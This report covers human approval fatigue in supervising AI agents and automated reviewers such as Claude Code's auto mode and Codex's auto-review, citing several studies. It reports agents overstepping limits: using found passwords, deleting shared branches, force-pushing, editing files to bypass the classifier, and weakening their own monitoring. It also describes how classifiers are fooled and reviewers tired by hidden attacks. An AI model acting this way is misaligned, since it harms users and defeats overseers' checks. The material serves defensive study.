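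Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight. They approve fewer individual actions, watch the agent, and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and probably a better use of their time than approving every command. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they stop. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

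Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. The furniture shop can't test a refund before the customer receives it. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's wider sample, and customer service made up no more than a few percent.

### What people notice while watching

In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tested whether people notice when an agent is working against them. They compromised agents and had 303 people use them for tasks such as answering email, choosing a job candidate or planning a trip. The email agent, for instance, sent private information in a reply and then deleted the message. Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

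With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed a problem. When an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output, 25% did. Technical professionals did slightly worse than everyone else. About three-quarters of all participants had said beforehand they were confident they could spot problems with AI. The study measured noticing rather than approval, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the 13.6%, but people who don't notice a problem have no reason to interrupt the agent.

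Supervision worked better in a study of web browsing. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined page designs that use defaults, hidden terms and similar tricks to lead people into choices they didn't intend. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, though they sometimes avoided a trap without recognizing it. But they paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

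Unlike the two experiments, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people over months of real work. It covered 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments per review on specific lines of code fell by 22% between each person's earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth. Approval of human programmers' changes in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone.

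The researchers think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. The 97% approval rate has the same problem, and planted errors avoid it in both cases.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in a coding agent's work and asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to supervise the agent. In some tasks, the agent's code violated a less obvious requirement but passed all the checks provided, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 errors (39%). When they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

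Some tasks contained an obvious error that made the checks fail. Participants caught 12 of the 24 hidden errors that came immediately after one of these tasks, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These groups are small, and the 11 tasks came from only six people, but participants' extra caution seems to have worn off after a single correct task.

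## Redesigning human review

Factories and airlines had trouble with human supervision of machines long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the job left to people once a machine runs a chemical plant or flies an aircraft. They watch the machine and take over if something goes wrong. Companies install the machine because it does the work better than the operator, yet they rely on the operator to notice when it does the work badly. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task" and described the job as "very boring but very responsible".

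### Why people get worse at supervising

Attention falls when problems are rare. Bainbridge cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display where very little happened. A common remedy was to make operators write down readings so that they had to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Users can presumably also click "approve" on an agent's actions without taking in what they are approving.

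Supervisors also lose track of what the system is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Skills fade with disuse too. Bainbridge noted a concern that early automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned the work by doing it, and that later supervisors would lack that experience. The furniture shop's employee recognizes a duplicate charge because he used to handle complaints himself, but a new colleague who has only approved the agent's refunds may not recognize one.

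People also tend to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues argue that all these problems apply to AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and the evidence from agents is stronger for some of its claims than for others.

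| What gets worse | Evidence from people using agents | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Attention when problems are rare | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, though the comparison is between different people | Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 |
| Willingness to disagree with the system | Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed 43 of 71 hidden errors, mostly with high confidence | Studies of automated advice |
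| Awareness of what the system is doing | Interviews and users' own accounts | Research on automated plants and aircraft |
| Skill at the underlying work | Users' own accounts | Research on plant operators |

Skill helps people catch errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners found and fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But this doesn't show that supervising agents makes people less skilled. One interviewee said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but it would take a long-term study of the same people to show how common this is.

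Approval fatigue also has causes other than tiredness. The same researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had done well so far. This is often sensible, because if nearly every request is harmless and the prompt doesn't show what the command will do, reading it carefully will rarely change the decision. An employer that wants people to keep reading has to give them fewer requests and make each one worth reading.

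### When extra prompts make an agent less safe

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous. A filter sends the 50 most suspicious to a reviewer, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The reviewer has time to read them properly and catches 60% of those 8, or about 5. If the employer instead sends all 1,000, and the reviewer catches only 10% of the dangerous actions, the reviewer stops 1.

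These numbers are invented, but they show what the result depends on:

dangerous actions stopped = D × c

Here D is the number of dangerous actions the reviewer sees, and c is the share the reviewer catches. Sending everything raises D only from 8 to 10, so c must stay above 48% for it to help. The filter doesn't have to be very good. If the 50 actions it selected included just 2 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would stop 1.2 on average. But a filter that chose at random would usually include none or one, and then sending everything would be better.

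Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this trade-off. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far, and C, the number the reviewer can handle before getting tired:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, and has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

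Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a programming agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan had labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer and the rest ran automatically. Turan then varied the threshold to see which value let the fewest dangerous actions through.

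| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer does worse because harmless requests tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when a filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, this attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the filter sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions, although enough of them would tire that reviewer too.

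Turan simulated a reviewer and didn't test any people. The formula assumes that the reviewer gets worse with fatigue, so the simulation can't show how quickly real reviewers tire or which threshold would be best for them. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Reducing fatigue would have limited benefit for someone who catches only 17% at the start.

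The employer also has to decide what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. It labeled 45 actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Human reviewers might disagree less, but the employer can't use a filter to determine how much risk it is willing to take.

### Approving a plan

An agent can ask for approval less often if the user approves its plan before it starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people, who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Some could edit the plan, while others had to accept it as it was.

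Letting people edit the agent's plans made the plans slightly worse on average. Three of the plans already scored 5 out of 5, and editing lowered their average scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing clearly improved only one of the three flawed plans. That plan had combined two actions in a single step, which caused the agent to leave out a transaction. The agent never completed this task correctly without editing, and did so about 10% to 13% of the time with it. Participants often trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible.

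Agents have improved since then and probably write fewer flawed plans, so users have fewer mistakes to fix but just as many chances to spoil a good plan.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone approving a high-level plan also can't catch a wrong value in a later tool call. In the case of the customer with two chairs, "Find the duplicate charge and refund it" would have been a good plan.

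Most agents aren't bound by their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the mismatch between what an agent says it will do and what it does the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". CaMeL closes much of this gap because its plan is a program that ordinary software runs.

An agent's final report may not reveal that the agent departed from its plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed 5,851 real programming sessions and compared agents' plans, tool calls and reports where all three were available. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work. Someone who approved the plan and then read the report could easily conclude that the agent had followed the plan.

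Plan approval is still useful for checking that the agent has understood the goal. It can't replace a check on what the agent does.

### Reviewing finished work in batches

Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes at once. The furniture shop's agent could prepare refunds and replies for ten complaints and hold them until the employee has reviewed them. Two refunds to the same customer would be much easier to notice side by side than in separate prompts an hour apart. The software could also list the riskiest refunds first, while the employee is still paying attention.

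Reviewers should see the actual changes, because agents' reports leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a good summary leaves out routine steps, but the reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so reviewers would get no extra detail when it mattered.

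*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how many agent actions a person should review at once. In the study, 48 people supervised agents and fixed any mistakes, either at the end of a task or at several points during it. Checking during the task reduced average completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. They had less work to redo when they found an error early. The time saved doesn't show whether they also caught more errors.

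Checking after every step would be too much. One participant in a smaller study by the same researchers said that in that case, "I'd rather do it myself." A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each check takes a minutes, each step takes s minutes, and the agent makes a mistake in a share p of its steps. If the user checks every k steps, finds every mistake and redoes the work from that point, the extra time per step is roughly

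a/k + p × s × k/2

The first part is the time spent checking, and the second is the time spent redoing work. The total is lowest when

k = √(2a / (p × s))

If a check takes two minutes, each step takes half a minute, and 1% of steps go wrong, the user should check about every 28 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.25%, the best interval doubles to about 57 steps, so the user still needs half as many checks.

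This calculation assumes that redoing the work fixes the mistake. A batch of unsent replies meets that condition, but a deleted database may not.

### Saving live approval for actions that can't be undone

An employer can review most work afterward and require approval beforehand only for actions that are both serious and irreversible. Asking for approval after such an action would only notify the user. Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, so this policy could leave about 8 approval prompts per 1,000 calls.

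Some programmers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's corporate customers. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto lets the automated reviewer handle most work but checks each tool call by hand when the agent is changing production systems. Engineers at the two other companies keep manual control over messages to other people. Anthropic published these success stories to promote auto mode, so they show that the arrangement is practical but not that the engineers catch what they should.

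The only direct comparison is less encouraging. In Yan's simulated day, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions for a second group of 44 people. They decided on the other 10, including all 7 that the user hadn't asked for. They blocked 54% of those 7, while people who decided on all 18 actions blocked 60%, so fewer prompts didn't make people more selective. But the session took about 11 minutes, too short to show much about whether fewer prompts would prevent fatigue over a working day.

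The rule also has to fit the business. Every reply the furniture shop sends is a message to another person, so asking for approval of each one would bring back 40 prompts a day. The shop could instead have the agent ask only before refunding a customer who has two orders for the same amount or has already had a refund that month. Ordinary software can find these cases, and either condition could have stopped one of the mistakes described earlier.

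### Changing or stopping an action

If a prompt offers only "approve" and "refuse", a user may approve a slightly flawed action rather than risk wasting useful work. Letting the user correct details such as the amount or recipient avoids this problem.

He and colleagues also tested this kind of correction by letting some participants give the agent feedback or replace its next action while it worked. This clearly helped in one of the six tasks, where the agent tended to choose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, being able to correct the agent raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. Most people who could correct the agent still got the wrong itinerary, and taking part in both planning and execution increased mental workload.

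Interrupting a running agent is harder because the user has to notice the problem first. Six of the eight people in the smaller study by Zhou and colleagues said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. An agent that pauses at agreed points solves part of this problem. There is still no good measure of how many harmful actions people prevent by interrupting.

Some failures, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, happen too fast for a human reviewer to stop. Bainbridge argued that a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

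### Planting errors

An employer can check whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally planting a bad request, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change duties or get more training. The harness must ensure that approving a planted request has no effect.

One planted request a day would give the furniture shop's employee far more practice than the real dangerous request he might see every 12 days. It would also give the shop a rough measure of how well he reviews. If he caught 10 of the roughly 20 he would see in a month, his true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The shop could tell that he was missing a lot but couldn't fairly rank him against a colleague who caught 12.

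Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. A planted request doesn't make the agent fail, but reviewers may still think the agent is less reliable than it is. Telling them that a request was planted soon after they answer it should prevent this.

Feedback may help reviewers improve. Halfway through the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw which of their solutions had passed a fuller set of tests. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors before this feedback and 51% afterward. The study had no group that continued without feedback, so the improvement could have come from practice.

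An employer could also track how quickly people approve requests. In that study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although they probably spent some of the extra time fixing it. The researchers learned little from eye movements and heart measurements. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of tracking is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also wait before clicking.

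### Breaks, rotation and independent reviewers

Reviewers could work short shifts to stay within the half-hour limit on vigilance. But if a reviewer needs 15 to 30 minutes to understand what an agent is doing, changing reviewers every half hour would leave nobody with a good understanding of a long project. Rotation should work better for the furniture shop, where each complaint is separate. The evidence for rotation comes mainly from other kinds of monitoring, and no test seems to show how much it helps people who review agents.

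Reviewers can also keep doing some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short time in every shift. The furniture shop's employee could handle 4 of the 40 daily complaints himself, which would take about 20 minutes. This would give him recent experience of normal complaints, and it would give a colleague who had never done the job a chance to learn it. Again, this is a reasonable inference from other fields, but researchers haven't shown it for agents.

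Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the reviewer be someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. An agent's user usually does, because approving gets the work finished. One of the AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted being less careful when in a hurry because they just needed to get the work done, and the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also varied their oversight with time pressure. These accounts support the recommendation, but they don't measure how much better an independent reviewer would do.

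A bookkeeper who isn't responsible for clearing complaints could approve the shop's larger refunds. They would need access to the customer's payments and enough time to check them. If the shop expected 200 approvals an hour from the bookkeeper too, they would have the same reason to click quickly as everyone else.

### Practice, better displays and better models

People may learn to supervise agents as they learned to use search engines, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that experience is enough. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often gave AI agents work were no better at finding hidden errors than people who rarely did. Participants improved between rounds, which suggests that people might learn if someone shows them what they missed, but in ordinary work a missed error may never come to light. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the comparison with search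 engines, noting that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions during a long task.

Better displays help more clearly. Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different display:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
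| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around what the action would do | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The best display more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved. Most of the improvement came from showing them more information, and the added benefit of organizing it better could be due to chance. But people also took twice as long to decide, which would be hard to keep up over hundreds of requests. As with the ordinary prompt, these results may not hold when unsafe requests are rare.

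A clearer display can also make people too sure of themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors in long records of agents' actions. A redesigned display increased their confidence, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suggest that green checkmarks may have contributed, since some were incorrect.

The strongest objection is that better-aligned models will need less review. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown that alignment will remove the need for oversight, and that training on tired users' approvals could make alignment worse. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's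 work and 29.6% of the other's.

A safer model can reduce harm even if it makes its reviewer less effective. Suppose a model takes 10 dangerous actions a day and the reviewer catches half of them, so about 5 get through. A safer model takes only 1 a day, but the reviewer, who now almost never sees one, catches just 5% of them. Slightly less than 1 a day now gets through, but the reviewer is stopping only one every 20 days. The employer could reasonably move most of the hours spent on review to protections that don't depend on anyone's attention.

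## Automated reviewers that replace the user's approval

An automated reviewer is a protection that doesn't depend on a person's attention. Anthropic introduced one, Claude Code's auto mode, in March 2026. OpenAI added auto-review to Codex a month later, and Amazon added "Approve for me" to Kiro, its programming agent, in November.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, for example using a password it finds because the task seems to need one. It may misjudge what an action will affect. Instructions hidden in a file or web page may have diverted it. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March it didn't see in practice. The company tuned auto mode for overeagerness and misjudgment because it had real examples of both from internal testing.

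A tool call goes through these steps:

1. The harness runs the call without review if it can't change anything, such as a file search, or if one of the user's narrow allow rules covers it. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to run any program, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the review.
2. The harness also lets the agent edit files inside the project without review. Programmers usually keep a history of these files, so they can look through the changes later.
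3. Everything else goes to a classifier, here a model that sorts calls into "allow" and "block". This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier's first check is a one-word answer with no reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the first check blocks the call, the classifier gets the same material again and reasons through it before answering. The second answer replaces the first.
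5. If the call runs, a separate probe scans the result for hidden instructions. When something looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text.

Most calls pass the first check, so the model does the slow and expensive reasoning for only a small share of them.

The classifier works from more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and a description of which systems belong to the user. By default, it treats only the project the agent is working in as trusted, and a company can add its own servers and rules. It must also determine whether the user authorized the action. Under Anthropic's instructions, asking for a result doesn't authorize every step toward it, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission to fix it.

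In one case from Anthropic's log of misbehavior, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete a batch of them. Auto mode would block this command because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

Anthropic withholds the tools' results and the agent's own messages from the classifier, which sees only the user's messages and the tool calls. If the classifier also saw the agent's messages, an agent could mislead it by writing that the user had already approved an action.

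The classifier got worse at judging overeager actions when Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the tool results. Withholding the user's messages along with those inputs gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The classifier therefore has less information than a careful person at the same prompt. By August, Anthropic had begun to give it a few selected facts. Before an upload, its input now includes whether the destination is public, which it needs to apply the kind of data-destination rule described earlier. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, its input includes what work could be lost.

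Agents can also delegate work to other agents. The second agent receives its instructions as if a user had written them, so everything it does looks authorized. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the instructions at the handoff, when it can still compare them with what the person asked for. It also checks the second agent's actions when the work comes back, but at that point it only adds a warning.

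### What follows a refusal

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running in the background with no user to ask, it stops.

The agent needs to be able to continue after a refusal because false alarms are likely in long sessions. In March, Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. At that rate, a session with 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. If each one stopped the agent until a person came back, auto mode would be impractical for overnight work.

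Anthropic has since added hard denies for actions such as sending company secrets to an outside server. The classifier should never approve these actions, even if the user asks. A user who still wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode launched as a research preview that users had to turn on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

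Less than five months later, on August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and said it would email Enterprise administrators before making the same change on their plan. By November 12, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Background sessions and those set up for US health-privacy rules still started with manual approval.

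The October change brought automated review to people who don't write software. Anthropic tested auto mode before the rollout, but the figures it published in August apply only to Claude Code. The furniture shop can't undo a sent letter the way programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

### Codex and Dots

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex works freely inside its sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to act outside it, such as contacting a blocked website or editing a file elsewhere on the computer.

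| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most actions other than reading, searching and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or use certain connected apps |
| What it receives | User's messages, tool calls and a few added facts | User's messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible updates |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
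| How a user can overrule it | Leave auto mode or run the command personally | Approve one blocked action for one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

Codex's reviewer can see whether an order number came from a real search, which Claude Code's classifier can't. But Codex's reviewer also reads any instructions an attacker has hidden in the search results. Neither design is obviously better, and tests of the two products can't show which is better because the underlying models also differ.

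*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how auto-review works at OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted a user.

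The reviewer also refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached. It approved 99.1% of real requests, which shows that it rarely interrupts an agent's work. As with human reviewers, a high approval rate doesn't show that the approvals were right.

Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review does not guarantee security, and that their own testers misled it into approving commands. It also isn't meant to catch a model that is hiding its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

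Dots also use auto-review, but the figures from Codex may not apply to a dot that arranges travel or answers email. OpenAI has kept a person involved in some decisions. Ortiz reports that ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval.

Amazon's reviewer can also ask the user when it isn't sure. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users of Kiro's command-line version had approved 97.1% of permission prompts in a sample week, almost the same rate as in Claude Code.

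### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

| | False alarms on real calls | Misses on 52 overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

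The second check can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 10 of them dangerous. The first check alone would catch about 9 of the 10 and block about 850 harmless calls. With both checks, auto mode would catch about 8 and block about 40 harmless calls. Adding the second check lets through one more dangerous call and avoids about 810 false alarms. This is probably a good trade, since people who face hundreds of false alarms tend to switch the reviewer off. Even with both checks, though, roughly five of every six blocked calls would be harmless.

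The furniture shop's agent makes about 200 calls a day, so it would take 50 working days, or ten weeks, to reach 10,000. If the same rates applied to refunds, the shop would have slightly less than one false alarm a day and miss about two dangerous calls over those ten weeks.

The 17% is very uncertain. It corresponds to 9 of the 52 actions, and with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. In the example, auto mode might catch 7 to 9 of the 10 dangerous calls. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

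Anthropic also found the 52 actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterward. The sample leaves out overreaching that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on it. The sample also can't show whether people would have done worse than the classifier, because people had already caught some of these actions.

### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger and then wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

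In one example, a user told an agent to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project). The agent tried to force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. The classifier identified the force-push but treated the user's request as permission for it, although cleaning up a pull request doesn't require overwriting anyone's work. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action.

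Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. A stricter reading of consent would presumably block more of what users want. If the shop's employee asks an agent to "resolve" a complaint, he probably means to allow a refund but not the cancellation of another order, though his wording doesn't distinguish between them.

Agents can make the same mistake about their own safeguards. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission to do so.

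Reviewers do much better when permission is explicit. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers the same action with different evidence about who had authorized it. For example, a refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half of the 160 cases wrong. Two of the eight reviewers tested, both based on downloadable general-purpose or safety models, got every case right. One of the others approved 58 of the 80 forbidden actions.

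This suggests that employers could prevent some misreadings by writing down what an agent may do. A reviewer can check an agent's actions much more easily against "Refund confirmed duplicate charges up to $200, and cancel nothing" than against "resolve the complaints".

But a reviewer that defers to the user's message relies on the user having written all of it. In *Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, auto mode allowed every tool call that the researchers had requested in the user's own message. Users mostly want this, but if an employee pastes a customer's email into the prompt, the reviewer may treat a demand in that email as the employee's own request.

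### Effects that the command doesn't show

The classifier can also miss a dangerous action because the action never reaches it. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in April with 128 requests that made the goal clear but left the target or the risk vague. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of these were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. For example, when an agent couldn't find the usual command for cleaning something up, it often edited the underlying file instead.

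Overall, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and don't consider their result a contradiction of Anthropic's 17%. Their test also came before Anthropic's improvements. But requests with a clear goal and vague limits, such as "resolve the overnight complaints," are common in offices.

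Even when a command reaches the classifier, its text may reveal little. The classifier can read a script the agent wrote, because writing it was a tool call. For a script that was already in the project, the classifier normally receives only the command that starts it.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested automated review on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time without a reviewer and 62.7% of the time with auto mode as the reviewer.

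The researchers ran the official Claude Code software but replaced its models, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Their result therefore concerns the design of auto mode, not the miss rate of Anthropic's product. A stronger model might be more suspicious, but suspicion alone doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers gave their own reviewer the full conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer also blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless twins.

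Caper runs a command before an automated reviewer decides whether to approve it. It saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command in a sandbox without network access, and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the copy. With Caper in place of auto mode's classifier, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and 2% of their harmless counterparts were blocked. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command.

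Caper is suited to work on files, but it can't issue a refund as a trial and then reverse it. An attacker could also write a program that does nothing harmful until it runs outside the sandbox, and the researchers didn't test for this.

Willison raised a similar problem when auto mode became the default. A project's instructions might tell the agent to install an ordinary-looking package before running the tests, and the package might steal data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

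### Three later tests

Anthropic published three further sets of results in August.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

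In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's auto-review.

This result is weak evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works, because only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, and auto-review reduced their success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review after the test.

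Ten attempts at the same scenario aren't ten independent tests, so with only 72 scenarios, the evaluation could easily have missed a method that works in one case out of 50. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a security researcher reported later in August getting past auto mode in most runs, though there were only a handful.

The third set is the comparison of flagged real sessions described earlier. Serious harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

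It is tempting to line these numbers up and conclude that auto mode's failure rate fell from 17% to 7% to zero. But they are percentages of different things:

| Test | What the percentage is a share of | Result with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that overreached | 17% missed |
| Ji and colleagues | Dangerous actions after deliberately vague requests | 81% missed |
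| Anthropic's 1,053-person experiment | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% missed |
| Apollo Research | Attacks designed to get past the classifier | 12% missed, then 7% |
| Trajectory Labs | Attempts to divert an agent with hidden instructions | 0% succeeded |
| Anthropic, flagged sessions | Real sessions already under suspicion | 2.4% seriously harmful |

Attacks in Trajectory Labs' test had to fool both the agent and the classifier, while Apollo's had to fool only the classifier. The 2.4% figure leaves out the dangerous actions that auto mode stopped, so it isn't a miss rate. Employers still have to rely mostly on the 52 cases from March to estimate how often auto mode will miss an agent's ordinary mistakes.

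### Whether to replace the user

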